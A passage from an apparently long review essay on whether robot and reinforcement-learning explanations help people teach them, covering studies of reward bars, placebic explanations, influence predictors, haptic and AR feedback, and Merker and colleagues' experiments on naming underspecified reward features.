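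Full explanations improved players' estimates further in the second half of the game, but didn't detectably improve what the scouts learned. The explanations also added about ten minutes to the game. Yuan and colleagues suggest that players may have had no attention left to use the extra detail, or that accepting and rejecting routes gave them too few ways to express it. In a game with only eight possible combinations of answers, a partial understanding may be enough to choose the best one.

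Two features of the study make its results less certain. The full explanations described the scouts' priorities, so they partly gave away the answers to the test of understanding. The researchers also excluded 13 people as statistical outliers because of their alignment scores, which were the study's outcome measure. Trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination.

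### Touch, light and augmented reality

Robots can convey what they have learned without words or changes to their motion. The review by Habibian and colleagues, later published in *The International Journal of Robotics Research* as *A survey of communicating robot learning during human-robot interaction*, covers lights, sounds, touch and augmented reality headsets, which overlay images on the real scene. Pictures suit detailed information, such as a planned trajectory. A beep or a squeeze on the wrist conveys much less, but it can alert someone who is looking elsewhere.

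A more immersive display doesn't necessarily help people find mistakes. In one experiment described in the review, people identified faulty robot motions equally well on a screen and in augmented reality, although they preferred augmented reality. According to the review, badly designed combinations of signals can also confuse people and reduce their trust.

Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, combined a headset with a wristband. While a person steered a robot arm with a joystick, the robot inferred which of several known goals the person wanted, such as the shelf where a cup should go. The headset displayed the trajectories that the robot considered likely. When the robot needed guidance, it in effect asked for it through the wristband, which squeezed and then vibrated to suggest, for example,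 whether the person should steer up or down. Participants, who also had another task to do, taught the robot more efficiently and spent less time on it with both devices than with either alone.

Touch can also show where in a task the robot needs help. In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022), ten people guided a robot arm by hand through tasks whose beginning or end was missing from its training. Pouches around the arm inflated as the robot became less certain. People then retaught only the part they thought it was unsure about. With the pouches on the arm, they finished faster and the robot's confidence rose more than when the same information appeared on a screen or in pouches on the table. But they didn't identify the right part significantly better than with the screen (p = 0.287), and the rise in confidence doesn't necessarily mean the robot became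 more accurate.

The review includes its own small experiment, in which 12 people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair by correcting its movements. When they had only the arm's motion to judge by, they misjudged which chair leg it was working on in 35% of trials, and so corrected the wrong part of the task. This never happened when a screen, or a headset and wristband, showed where the robot planned to go and how sure it was. The robot made the smallest errors after people taught it with the headset and wristband. However, people liked the screen best, and several complained that the headset was heavy.

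These results support adding a signal to a robot's ordinary motion, but they don't show that such signals are better than carefully chosen questions. The robots in the chair and inflatable-pouch experiments also learned to imitate actions rather than infer a reward. Their signals showed people where the robot would go or where it was unsure, which a teacher could use without knowing about reward weights.

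## The case for doubting that explanations help

An explanation takes attention that a teacher may need for something else, such as keeping a cup upright. If the teacher can't use the explanation to give a better demonstration, that attention was wasted. The teacher may still be pleased with the explanation, because people like getting reasons.

Explanations can also make people change correct predictions to wrong ones. Suppose an explanation corrects half of the wrong predictions people would otherwise make, but also leads them to abandon an eighth of the right ones. Someone who would have predicted the robot correctly 30% of the time now gets about 61% right. Someone who would have been right 80% of the time still gets 80% right, but has done extra work. So a doubter can accept that explanations contain useful information and still question whether people gain enough from it, often enough,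 to outweigh the added errors and work.

### Splitting a predicted score into kinds of reward

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the experiment in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, which *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) analyzes at greater length. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which an agent controls a tank and must attack one of the four objects around it. The agent gains points when enemies are harmed and loses points when it or its friends are. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

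The agent played 30,000 practice games to learn how much reward each attack would eventually bring. Reward decomposition splits this prediction into kinds:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is a possible action, and each term on the right is the future reward of one kind, such as the points for destroying enemy forts. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Each reward bar shows one of these terms for one action, so with four possible attacks and six kinds of reward, the screen shows 24 bars.

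With invented numbers, and leaving out three kinds that come to zero, the bars for two attacks might show this:

| Kind of reward | Attack the big fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy forts damaged | 40 | 20 |
| Enemy forts destroyed | 60 | 90 |
| Friendly forts damaged | −10 | −50 |
| Total | 90 | 60 |

Someone who sees only the totals learns that the agent prefers the big fort. The bars also show that the agent expects attacking the small fort to earn slightly more from enemies, 110 points rather than 100, but to lead to more harm to its friends later. The attack would leave the agent healthier, so it might live long enough to reach a map with only friends to attack.

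A reward bar combines something's weight in the learned reward with how much of it the agent expects to happen. A teacher who sees a bar of −50 for harming friends can't tell from the bar whether the penalty is too large or the agent is wrong about how often it will have to harm them.

### What people could describe

The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. They assigned each session to one of four conditions: no explanation, reward bars, saliency maps, or both. A saliency map highlights the parts of the game that most affect the agent's predictions. To make one, the researchers' program altered one property of an object, such as its health, and measured how much the predicted reward changed.

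Every participant worked through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they saw the map, predicted what the agent would attack and gave a reason, and only then saw its choice and any explanation. An explanation could therefore help only with later predictions. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded each description to get a mental-model score, a measure of the person's internal picture of how the agent worked. Four basic ideas were worth a quarter of the marks each: the agent is consistent, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies before friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. The researchers gave small bonuses for subtler observations and deducted a few marks for mistakes.

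Only people who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). But each group had only about 30 people, which may have been too few to show an effect of reward bars alone. When the researchers combined the two groups that saw bars and compared them with the two that didn't, the bars were associated with better scores (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was less clear (p = 0.086).

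It's also unclear whether people needed both explanations. Those who saw both got more detailed saliency maps, with a separate row for each kind of reward, than those who saw only maps, and the extra detail may have helped them. The grading probably also favoured people who had seen the bars. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen bars, and a chart of predicted scores makes that idea obvious.

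A better argument for the bars is that they helped a few people find a fault. During training, the agent sometimes took random actions, including attacks on friends. It stopped doing this after training, but its predictions still allowed for random actions, so they included penalties it would almost never receive. All eight people who noticed this had seen reward bars. A teacher would need this kind of insight. But more than 50 others saw the bars and didn't mention the fault.

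### What people could predict

Better descriptions didn't reliably lead to better predictions. Anderson and colleagues report that each of the four groups, including the one with no explanation, did best on several decisions. No group improved during the session.

On four of the 14 decisions, at least three quarters of the people without explanations were right, so an explanation could add little. On three others, people without explanations did best and people with both kinds of explanation did worst. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. Someone with no explanation predicted this simply because that enemy had the lowest health, while someone with both explanations tried to account for the agent's own health, who was a friend and how much health the enemies had, and chose the wrong target.

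Reward bars did seem to help people spot one odd strategy. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, even when a tank threatened a friendly city. On all three decisions that involved an enemy tank, both groups with bars predicted better than both groups without. This may be because none of the six kinds of reward was for tanks. Even so, 77% of all participants got one of the three wrong. Everyone who had seen only reward bars was also wrong on a different decision, which may have depended on the agent's own health.

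The reasons people wrote down suggest what went wrong. Many people with bars tried to imagine the next set of bars and predicted the action from that. People who had only bars mentioned the game's current state significantly less often than any other group. Anderson and colleagues suspect these people may have spent too much of their limited time looking at the bars. If so, a teacher who studies a chart of the coffee robot's reward might pay less attention to where the laptop is.

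People who saw reward bars also reported more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). For people who saw both, the extra time at every decision was more than the extra time for bars plus the extra time for maps. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. A crowded screen and an eight-minute limit on most decisions may explain part of this, and a less crowded display might do better. Anderson and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether reward bars helped people predict what the agent would do.

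An average over all 14 decisions would have hidden most of this, because gains on the hard decisions and losses on the easy ones cancel out. The experiment is therefore some evidence that the effect of bars on prediction depends on whether the person needed help, but poor evidence that they have no effect.

### Seven explanations with the same accuracy

The study in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the source of a questionnaire described earlier, compared a much wider range of explanations. It concerns explanations of decisions in general, and participants did not have to understand a reward. The 286 online participants answered common-sense questions about imaginary people with help from a virtual assistant, pictured as a robot. In the main part of the study, the assistant suggested the wrong answer to five of the 14 questions.

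Each participant got one of seven kinds of explanation or none. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and when a suggestion was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer. Afterwards, participants rated how understandable and useful the explanations were on 30 items, for a total score between 30 and 210.

| Explanation | What people saw | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | What would have to change for the second-likeliest answer to win | 177 |
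| Case-based | Three similar questions with their answers | 172 |
| Templated sentence | The most relevant detail in the question | 170 |
| Feature importance | A table scoring the relevance of each detail | 167 |
| Crowd-sourced | A sentence giving the share of experts behind each answer | 166 |
| Decision tree | A flow chart of three true-or-false checks | 164 |
| None | Only the suggestion | 158 |
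| Probability scores | A table with the probability of each answer | 145 |

People rated only counterfactual explanations significantly higher than no explanation (p = 0.012). They rated probability scores, which give the assistant's confidence in each answer, significantly lower than every other kind of explanation. People may therefore find it more annoying than informative when a robot reports that it is "90% sure".

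Although the eight groups rated the explanations differently, they didn't differ significantly on anything else the researchers measured, including accuracy, trust, the time people took, and how often they accepted the assistant's advice. People's ratings were much more closely correlated with how far they trusted the assistant (0.56) than with how accurate they were (0.15).

The researchers take the correlation with accuracy as a sign that explainability improves performance, but it could equally mean that people who did well felt they had understood more. The biggest problem with the questionnaire is that people who had received no explanations still rated them favourably, with an average score of 158 on a scale whose midpoint is 120.

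This study is weaker evidence about whether explanations can help people perform better, because adults already have common sense and the assistant had little to teach them. A person teaching a robot doesn't already know the robot's learned weights.

### Explanations that please people without helping them

Giving people an explanation with no useful information is a more direct way to separate how much they like explanations from how much explanations help them. The coffee robot could say, "I took this path because it had the highest score." That is true of every path it takes, so a teacher learns nothing from it about how the robot treats laptops. Researchers call such explanations placebic, after placebo pills.

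Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared placebic explanations with useful ones. They asked 189 participants to choose the ages at which imaginary Americans should claim Social Security to receive the most money over their lifetimes. Participants first practised on ten cases and saw the best answers after each one. During practice, a third of them also got useful explanations, a third got placebic ones and a third got none. They then did ten more cases without help, and earned bonuses for accuracy.

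People found the useful and placebic explanations equally satisfying, but those given useful explanations earned larger bonuses than those given placebic ones (p = 0.0075) or none (p = 0.036). Their choices were also closer to the best ages than the placebic group's (p = 0.0025), but not significantly closer than those of people given no explanation (p = 0.073). Placebic explanations did no better than no explanation on either measure.

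So a satisfaction survey would have missed the entire benefit of the useful explanations. Shymanski and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Chromik and colleagues, in which people given inadequate explanations overestimated their understanding, then lowered their ratings after taking a test. A robot could likewise ask its teacher to predict one path before the next lesson, so that a teacher who got it wrong would learn that they hadn't understood.

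### Telling people which reward made the difference

The best reply to the doubters in this line of research comes from Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. They start from the problem that a trained agent keeps only a total for each action. If it takes the long way round to avoid some stairs, the total for the long way is higher, but nothing in that number mentions stairs. Their solution is to train an extra model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward. It learns alongside the agent, from the agent's own experience, according to the rule

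U(s, a) = |r| + γ × max U(s′, a′)

where r is the reward from that one source on the next step, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The bars around r remove the minus sign from penalties, so U measures how strongly a source affects a place, whether it is good or bad. γ reduces the influence with distance. In the first experiment it was 0.5, so a danger with a penalty of 1 has an influence of 1 on the step that enters it, 0.5 one step earlier and 0.25 the step before that.

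The influence predictor can show things that a reward bar leaves out. An agent that always avoids the stairs may predict no loss of reward from them, so its bar for stairs could be nearly empty on either route. The influence predictor still gives a high value to the route that passes near them.

When a person asks why the agent didn't go up, the system simulates both routes and compares the average influence of each source along them. It then fills in a template to produce a sentence such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer". The emotional words come from the template, and the system calculates only the difference between two averages.

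Alabdulkarim and colleagues first tested these sentences with 81 people, who predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way across a grid. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. In the first round, the software picked the dangerous shape after each person had answered, so that everyone was wrong. Participants then saw either an explanation or only the correct answer, and made two more predictions with the same shape dangerous.

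| Explanation | Right in both later rounds |
|---|---|
| Sentence about the influence of rewards | 86% |
| Average predicted reward for each route | 67% |
| Heat map of predicted reward | 63% |
| None | 55% |

The sentences did significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the other two kinds of explanation. They had an obvious advantage because they named the dangerous shape, which people had to infer from the other kinds. In this experiment, people who liked their explanation did tend to do well with it. Nearly nine in ten of those who described theirs as useful were right in both rounds.

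A second experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent had to gather materials and build tools to reach a diamond. The experiment used 15 influence predictors, for events such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and losing health. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones (zombies became ducks, for example) so that people couldn't rely on common sense or on having played Minecraft.

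The 96 participants guessed which of two places the agent would go to for wood. One group then got an explanation of what the agent would prioritise after each choice, including that going to one of the forests would lead it to prioritise its health and avoid zombies. A second group got the agent's value for each option, 6.99 and 5.59, and a third got only the correct answer. Everyone then predicted what the agent would do, or avoid, next.

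| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of rewards | 41% | 72% |
| Value of each option | 28% | 28% |
| None | 38% | 34% |

People who learned about the influences also ranked the factors behind each choice by importance more accurately. Their average error was 1.2, compared with 3.1 for people who saw the values and 3.6 for people who saw nothing. Some of this gain came from remembering the explanation, since it listed many of the same factors. The two values were accurate but gave people nothing they could apply to a new decision.

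The two groups gave similar ratings, differing significantly only on whether the explanation had enough detail. One participant who had learned about the influences answered every question correctly but still complained that the agent's motivation made no sense. Researchers who relied on satisfaction ratings would have undervalued this explanation and overvalued the empty ones about pensions.

### How much doubt is reasonable

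Results like these show that explanations sometimes help. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) adds more evidence from an experiment in which people had to identify what had caused an agent's problem. When the cause was that an object the agent needed had moved, 86% of people with an explanation got it right, compared with 33% of people without one. In the hardest scenario the figures were 27% and 3%, so the explanation helped a great deal, but most people who had one still failed.

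The form of an explanation clearly affects how people rate it. The assistant's users preferred a sentence about expert votes to a table of probabilities, although both gave a percentage for each answer. It's less clear whether form affects what people can do. The sentences about Crafter did far better than a pair of values, but they also gave different information, since they named the dangers and the goals. A fair test would present the same facts as bars and as sentences and compare people's predictions. Until someone does this, it's safer to attribute the difference to the content. A coffee robot that names the laptop, even in a clumsy sentence, will probably help its teacher more than one that reports a total score in a polished chart.

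The doubt about liking as a measure of benefit holds up best. Ratings did not reflect a real benefit in the pension task, in Crafter, or when Gu and colleagues' teachers watched rollouts. They did match performance in Alabdulkarim and colleagues' grid experiment, and in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* people with explanations were both more accurate and more satisfied. But researchers can't tell from ratings alone whether they match performance, so they need to measure performance as well.

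Explanations also take up people's attention, but designers can reduce this burden. Anderson and colleagues suggest giving explanations on request, as Alabdulkarim and colleagues' system does, so that people who are already right don't have to read them. This has a serious weakness for teachers, because someone who hasn't noticed that the coffee robot undervalues the laptop has no reason to ask about it. The robot can't warn them either, because nothing is wrong according to its own reward. It can only flag the parts of the reward it is unsure of.

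Nobody in these experiments had to change what the agent had learned. Even when a correction succeeds after an explanation, much of the success may be due to the learning algorithm, as Merker and colleagues found.

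## Whether naming what the robot is unsure of leads to better demonstrations

A teacher whose demonstrations didn't show how much the laptop matters may well make the same mistake next time. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the robot name the feature it was unsure of before asking for more demonstrations. They then trained the robot on the new demonstrations, so their experiment tests correction as well as understanding. The robot improved when people heard the explanation and got slightly worse when they didn't. But it also used a special learning method on the explained demonstrations, and when the researchers removed that method, the advantage disappeared.

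### Why demonstrations can't separate indifference from inattention

As described earlier, Merker and colleagues replace the single β of the noisily rational model with one for each feature, which stands for how much attention the teacher pays to it:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + βₖwₖφₖ(ξ))

A teacher with a laptop weight of 1 and a laptop β of 0.5 produces the same mix of demonstrations as one with a weight of 0.1 and a β of 5, because the formula contains only the product of each β and its weight. With a thousand more demonstrations, the robot would learn that the product is 0.5, but not which teacher it has.

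The problem goes well beyond this formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into actions, biases included. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A teacher who wants to protect the laptop and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants to soak it and always picks the worst plan for doing so. Watching them in more situations doesn't distinguish the two. They argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't either, because the second teacher is about as simple to describe as the first. The robot needs some assumption about how people plan, which it can't learn from behaviour alone.

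Inattention also produces more orderly behaviour than random noise does. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers on a small grid with two patches of ice. Driving on ice carries no penalty in itself, but the car may slip into a parked car and lose 100 points. A driver who notices everything avoids both patches. One with a moderate tendency to ignore ice drives over one patch, and one with a strong tendency drives over both. All three have the same reward, but a robot that assumed full attention could conclude that the third driver doesn't mind hitting parked cars.

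Banerjee and colleagues could estimate such tendencies from behaviour, with varying accuracy, because their method takes the reward as given. A robot learning from a teacher knows neither the reward nor what the teacher is attending to, so Merker and colleagues try to control the attention. If the robot has just asked the teacher to concentrate on the laptop, it can assume that the laptop's β is high. If the new demonstrations still pass the laptop at many different distances, the laptop's weight is probably small, meaning the teacher doesn't care about that distance. This inference depends on people attending to what the robot names.

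### How the robot finds the feature to name

Someone who is trying to keep a cup away from a person will tend to produce similar distances every time. If they aren't trying, the distance depends on whatever else they are doing. Merker and colleagues therefore treat wide variation as a sign that a feature may be underspecified. Suppose that a teacher gives the coffee robot five demonstrations, with these invented clearances:

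| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance from person | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.00025 |
| Clearance from laptop | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.065 |

The variance is the sum of the squared differences from the average, divided by one less than the number of demonstrations. It is 260 times as large for the laptop as for the person. This difference is not decisive, because some features vary more than others even when people take equal care over them. Height above a table, for instance, might vary little because the arm has little room to move up and down.

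The robot needs an estimate of how much a feature varies when the teacher attends to it and when the teacher doesn't. The researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible combination of features, and generate 20 demonstrations for each combination. They repeatedly draw ten of these at random and record how much each feature varies. This gives two reference distributions per feature, one for teachers who attend to it and one for teachers who don't. Both roughly follow a chi-squared distribution, which makes the next calculation easy.

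Suppose that the person's variance has a likelihood of 0.40 if the teacher attended to the person and 0.02 if not. For the laptop, the figures are 0.03 with attention and 0.30 without. The robot considers every set of features that the teacher might have neglected and multiplies the matching likelihoods. If all four sets were equally likely beforehand, the result is:

| Neglected features | Likelihood | Probability |
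|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.012 | 9% |
| Laptop | 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 | 87% |
| Person | 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006 | Below 1% |
| Laptop and person | 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 | 4% |

The robot picks the most likely set and names the laptop. Multiplying in this way assumes that the features vary independently, given what the teacher attended to. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that real features are often correlated. On a crowded table, for example, steering away from the laptop may mean steering towards the person.

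The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight. The robot also shouldn't ask about features nobody cares about, such as the distance to an apple, which will vary widely because nobody cares about it. In simulations with four irrelevant objects on the table, the researchers had a large language model, GPT-5.2, judge each feature first. It kept a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome. This avoids pointless questions, but the robot would never ask about the apple even if a teacher were unusually concerned about it.

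The variance test could also wrongly indicate that a teacher paid careful attention to a feature. Merker and colleagues point out that some features may hardly change during training, for example because an obstacle is always at the edge of the workspace, and that teachers then can't show how to handle them. Such a feature would have low variance whether or not the teacher paid attention to it.

### Learning from two kinds of demonstration

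After naming the laptop, the robot collects new demonstrations and combines them with the old ones. It looks for a single set of weights that explains both, but assumes a different pattern of attention for each:

| Demonstrations | β for the laptop | β for the other features |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Low | High |
| New | High | Low |

The special weighting stops the robot from treating demonstrations focused on one feature as equally informative about every feature. The ordinary method (maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning) looks for weights that would lead, on average, to the same feature totals as the demonstrations. Suppose ten old demonstrations have an average clearance of 0.5 from the laptop and 0.7 from the person. In three new ones, the teacher concentrates on the laptop, and the averages are 0.8 and 0.5. Pooling all thirteen gives 0.57 and 0.65, so the robot learns only a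 little more about the laptop and loses some of what it had learned about the person. With the special weighting, it relies mainly on the new demonstrations for the laptop and on the old ones for the person.

Merker and colleagues first tested the whole procedure in simulation, with a robot arm carrying coffee. Simulated teachers gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four relevant features, and then up to five more. The robot recovered the intended reward faster than robots that asked about random features, and almost as fast as one that was given the neglected features. The advantage varied with the neglected features. When teachers had neglected height above the table, the robot did well even before any correction, because trajectories that were good on the other three features could also be good on height by chance.

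The simulated teachers attended to whatever the robot named and ignored everything else, which is what the special weighting assumes. The simulations therefore show that the method works if people respond as intended, but they can't show whether people do.

### Twelve people and a real robot arm

In the user study, 12 people guided a Franka robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. The researchers told them the robot was bad at the task and gave them four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from electronics and from people. They had to focus their demonstrations on whatever the robot didn't understand.

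Everyone tried three conditions, with the six possible orders spread evenly across participants:

- **Unguided.** The robot asked for a demonstration and gave no other information.
- **Rollout.** The robot performed a single rollout, then asked for a demonstration.
- **Explanation.** The robot named the feature it was uncertain about and asked for a demonstration focusing on that feature.

In each condition, participants practised on a robot that was unsure about keeping the mug upright. They then gave three demonstrations to a robot that was unsure about distance from people and three to one that was unsure about distance from the laptop, making 216 demonstrations in all. The researchers combined each person's demonstrations with a fixed initial set and trained a reward on them. They then scored the trajectories it ranked highest using the intended reward, which weighted all four features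 equally. Because training is partly random, they repeated it 100 times and used the median score.

A score of 1 equals the gap between the best and worst trajectories in the test set. The last row of the table comes from a further analysis, in which the researchers trained on the explained demonstrations without the special weighting.

| Condition | How the robot learned | Average change in score |
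|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Ordinary method | −0.018 |
| Rollout | Ordinary method | −0.016 |
| Explanation | Special weighting | +0.021 |
| Explanation | Ordinary method | −0.017 |

The first three rows show the study's main result. The differences between them are very unlikely to be due to chance (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001), and the explanation condition did significantly better than each of the other two. Watching a rollout was no better than getting no guidance (p = 0.966). The gain is small, about 2% of the scale, but three demonstrations may not be enough to change a reward much.

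The robot got worse in the other two conditions, which is surprising because people were trying to help it. The hand-guided demonstrations may have been less precise than the initial set on the features the robot had already learned. Pooling the two sets would then make the weights for those features less accurate without fixing the faulty weight.

### What is left without the special weighting

The last row of the table qualifies the main result. With the ordinary learning method, the explained demonstrations also left the robot performing worse than before, by almost exactly as much as the demonstrations from the other two conditions. The special weighting improved the score in the explanation condition by 0.038 (p < 0.001), which is about the size of the whole gap between that condition and the other two.

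When Merker and colleagues also applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183), although the trend still favoured the explanation. So the study found no reliable benefit from the explanation when the robot learned in the same way from everyone, with or without the weighting.

Merker and colleagues defend their main comparison by arguing that only the explanation justifies using the weighting. A robot that has just asked someone to focus on the laptop has good reason to treat the demonstration as a lesson about the laptop. In the other conditions, the person might have been focusing on any of the four features, so the robot would be guessing. On this reading, the explanation has to let the robot and the teacher agree on what the demonstration is about, so that the robot can learn the right thing from it, but it doesn't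 have to make demonstrations better in general.

Another interpretation is that the algorithm caused most of the improvement. The weighting assumes that people are attending only to the laptop. That was wrong in the unguided condition, where people had mostly tried to cover several goals at once, yet the weighting still narrowed the gap. This may be because half of the weighting doesn't depend on the explanation. That half makes the robot disregard what the old demonstrations suggest about the laptop, which a robot that has detected the problem can do without explaining it. The researchers compared the full weighting with no weighting. A more revealing test would apply the half that depends only on detection in every condition, and the half about the new demonstrations only for people who had heard the explanation.

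Earlier work shows that a robot can learn more from people just by better interpreting what they mean. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), 12 people pushed a moving robot arm to correct how it carried a cup. After each push, the robot updated either the weights of all the features in its reward or only the weight of the feature that the push had changed most. Participants knew which method the robot used, but the researchers didn't tell them to teach one feature at a time. When the robot had the wrong weights for both the cup's angle and its height above the table, updating one weight at a time led to a more accurate reward.

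When only the height was wrong, the results were mixed. Updating one weight at a time protected the cup's angle, which was already right, but left the robot with a worse height than updating all the weights together. So an algorithm's assumption about what a person is teaching can also do harm, and an explanation might be worth giving just to make that assumption safer.

The results better fit the interpretation that credits the algorithm, since demonstrations given after an explanation were no more useful to an ordinary learner than the others. But twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the explanation, and the study design may have hidden part of that benefit. In every condition, the robot was unsure first about people and then about the laptop, so someone who heard the explanations early could have guessed later, without them, what the robot was unsure about.

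### What people said they attended to

After each condition, participants reported which features they had emphasised. Each row below covers 24 answers, two from each person:

| Condition | Only the underspecified feature | That feature and others | Only other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Rollout | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Explanation | 12 | 11 | 1 |

People who were told the feature's name nearly always emphasised it, and half the time they emphasised nothing else. People who were shown a rollout failed to emphasise it in 9 of 24 cases, more than twice as often as people who got no guidance. Those without guidance mostly tried to emphasise every feature, including the right one. Seeing a rollout seems to have encouraged people to look for a particular fault, and they often picked the wrong one.

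These answers support the view that the explanation directed attention. But the weighting was only roughly right, because in almost half of the explained cases people also emphasised other features. The experimenter had also just read participants a request to focus on the named feature, so they may have reported what they thought they were supposed to do.

The demonstrations themselves are harder to interpret. They varied more on the features the robot hadn't named, as expected if people concentrated on the named one. When the robot named distance from people, the spread in laptop distances was 3.36 times as large as in the unguided condition, and the spread in how upright the mug stayed was 1.85 times as large. When it named the laptop, the spread in distance from people was 1.98 times as large. Merker and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were less attentive to features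 the robot hadn't mentioned.

But the named feature became more variable too:

| Named feature | Average, unguided | Average, rollout | Average, explanation | Spread, unguided | Spread, rollout | Spread, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from people | 0.412 | 0.393 | 0.418 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Distance from laptop | 0.378 | 0.360 | 0.380 | 0.062 | 0.109 | 0.137 |

In both tasks, the explanation hardly changed how far participants typically kept the mug from the thing the robot named. But compared with the unguided condition, the spread in that distance grew about 4.5 times when the robot named people and 2.2 times when it named the laptop. In each task, the spread grew by a larger factor for the named feature than for any other. That is odd if the spread on the other features grew because participants paid less attention to them, since participants were concentrating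 on the named feature.

The spreads measure how much participants' averages differed from one another, not how consistent each person was. They therefore show that people responded to the explanation in different ways, but not directly that anyone paid less attention to a feature. Participants could also choose where to move the mug, which may have added to the variation.

Merker and colleagues attribute the spread on the named feature to an ambiguity in the explanation. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance, coming closer to the laptop than they had in the other conditions. Others kept the mug as far away as they could. Both responses are sensible, because the explanation named a feature without giving the robot's current weight on it or what the robot would do. The coffee robot's teacher might give better demonstrations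 if the robot said, "I'm not sure how far to stay from the laptop, and at the moment I would pass this close".

### Why one rollout wasn't enough

Rollouts did not help here, but in the grid experiment by Gu and colleagues, people who saw them taught faster and better. The results may not conflict, because Gu and colleagues' teachers watched five rollouts after every round and could keep teaching for up to ten rounds, while Merker and colleagues' participants saw one trajectory before their three demonstrations.

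The two robots also had different kinds of faults. On the grid, the robot did badly when it started from certain places, and people could see which ones. The mug-carrying robot had a wrong weight, which a single path couldn't identify because the path depends on all four weights. If the mug passes close to the laptop, the weight on the laptop may be too low, or the robot may be making room for a person on the other side. People needed to see what the robot would have done with a different weight.

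Similarly, Gu and colleagues describe an augmented reality system that displays the robot's path with and without one of the things it has learned. The coffee robot could show its current path beside the one it would take if the laptop mattered more, and name the laptop as well. Merker and colleagues also suggest pairing a feature's name with a picture of the intended behaviour. Their study can't show whether the combination would work, because no participant received both a name and a rollout.

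Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred the rollout and two preferred no guidance. Those who liked rollouts often treated the path as something concrete to repair, and one found it easiest to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". This is a natural way to fix a path, but it may leave the weight that produced the path unclear. Those who liked explanations were glad to have one thing to concentrate on. One participant who preferred no guidance found that knowing the robot's problem meant thinking harder about how to correct it.

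The explanation didn't make the work measurably easier. Average workload was 25.6 out of 100 with the explanation, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after a rollout (p = 0.480). Demonstrations took about the same time in every condition, 15 to 17 seconds. This isn't surprising, since everyone had to guide the same arm along much the same route. If explanations save effort, they more likely do so by reducing the number of demonstrations the robot needs, which the study fixed at three.

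### What the researchers supplied

The explanation in this study was always correct because the researchers chose the underspecified feature and put its name into the sentence. The study therefore didn't test the variance method on people's own demonstrations, or what happens when the robot names the wrong feature. Participants also didn't give the initial demonstrations, so nobody had to correct their own mistakes, such as one they might have made because steering a mug past several hazards was too hard the first time.

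The researchers also gave participants all four goals and repeated them before each condition. This was a reasonable way to test whether the explanation directs attention, but it removed the problem the method is meant to solve. No participant could be indifferent to the laptop, so the robot never had to work out whether a teacher didn't care about it or hadn't paid attention to it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters and request demonstrations only if it does.

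Telling participants the goals may also have made the explanation look less useful than it would be in a home. A participant who had just heard that the mug should stay away from electronics didn't need the robot to mention the laptop, but someone who had never thought about the laptop would learn something from the explanation and might then give a very different demonstration.

Even after a perfect explanation, the teacher still has to physically demonstrate the task. Merker and colleagues later had the robot follow its explanation with comparison questions, because asking for more demonstrations burdens someone who has already struggled to give them.

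## Whether the same kind of explanation leads to better answers to comparison questions

Someone answering a comparison question doesn't have to steer anything, so an explanation mainly affects what they look at. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues told people about one underspecified feature, as in their demonstration study, and then asked them comparison questions. The robot learned a more accurate reward when people got this explanation, but it also interpreted their answers differently. In simulations, the explanation eventually limited the robot's learning.

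### Keeping the good lessons and forgetting the bad ones

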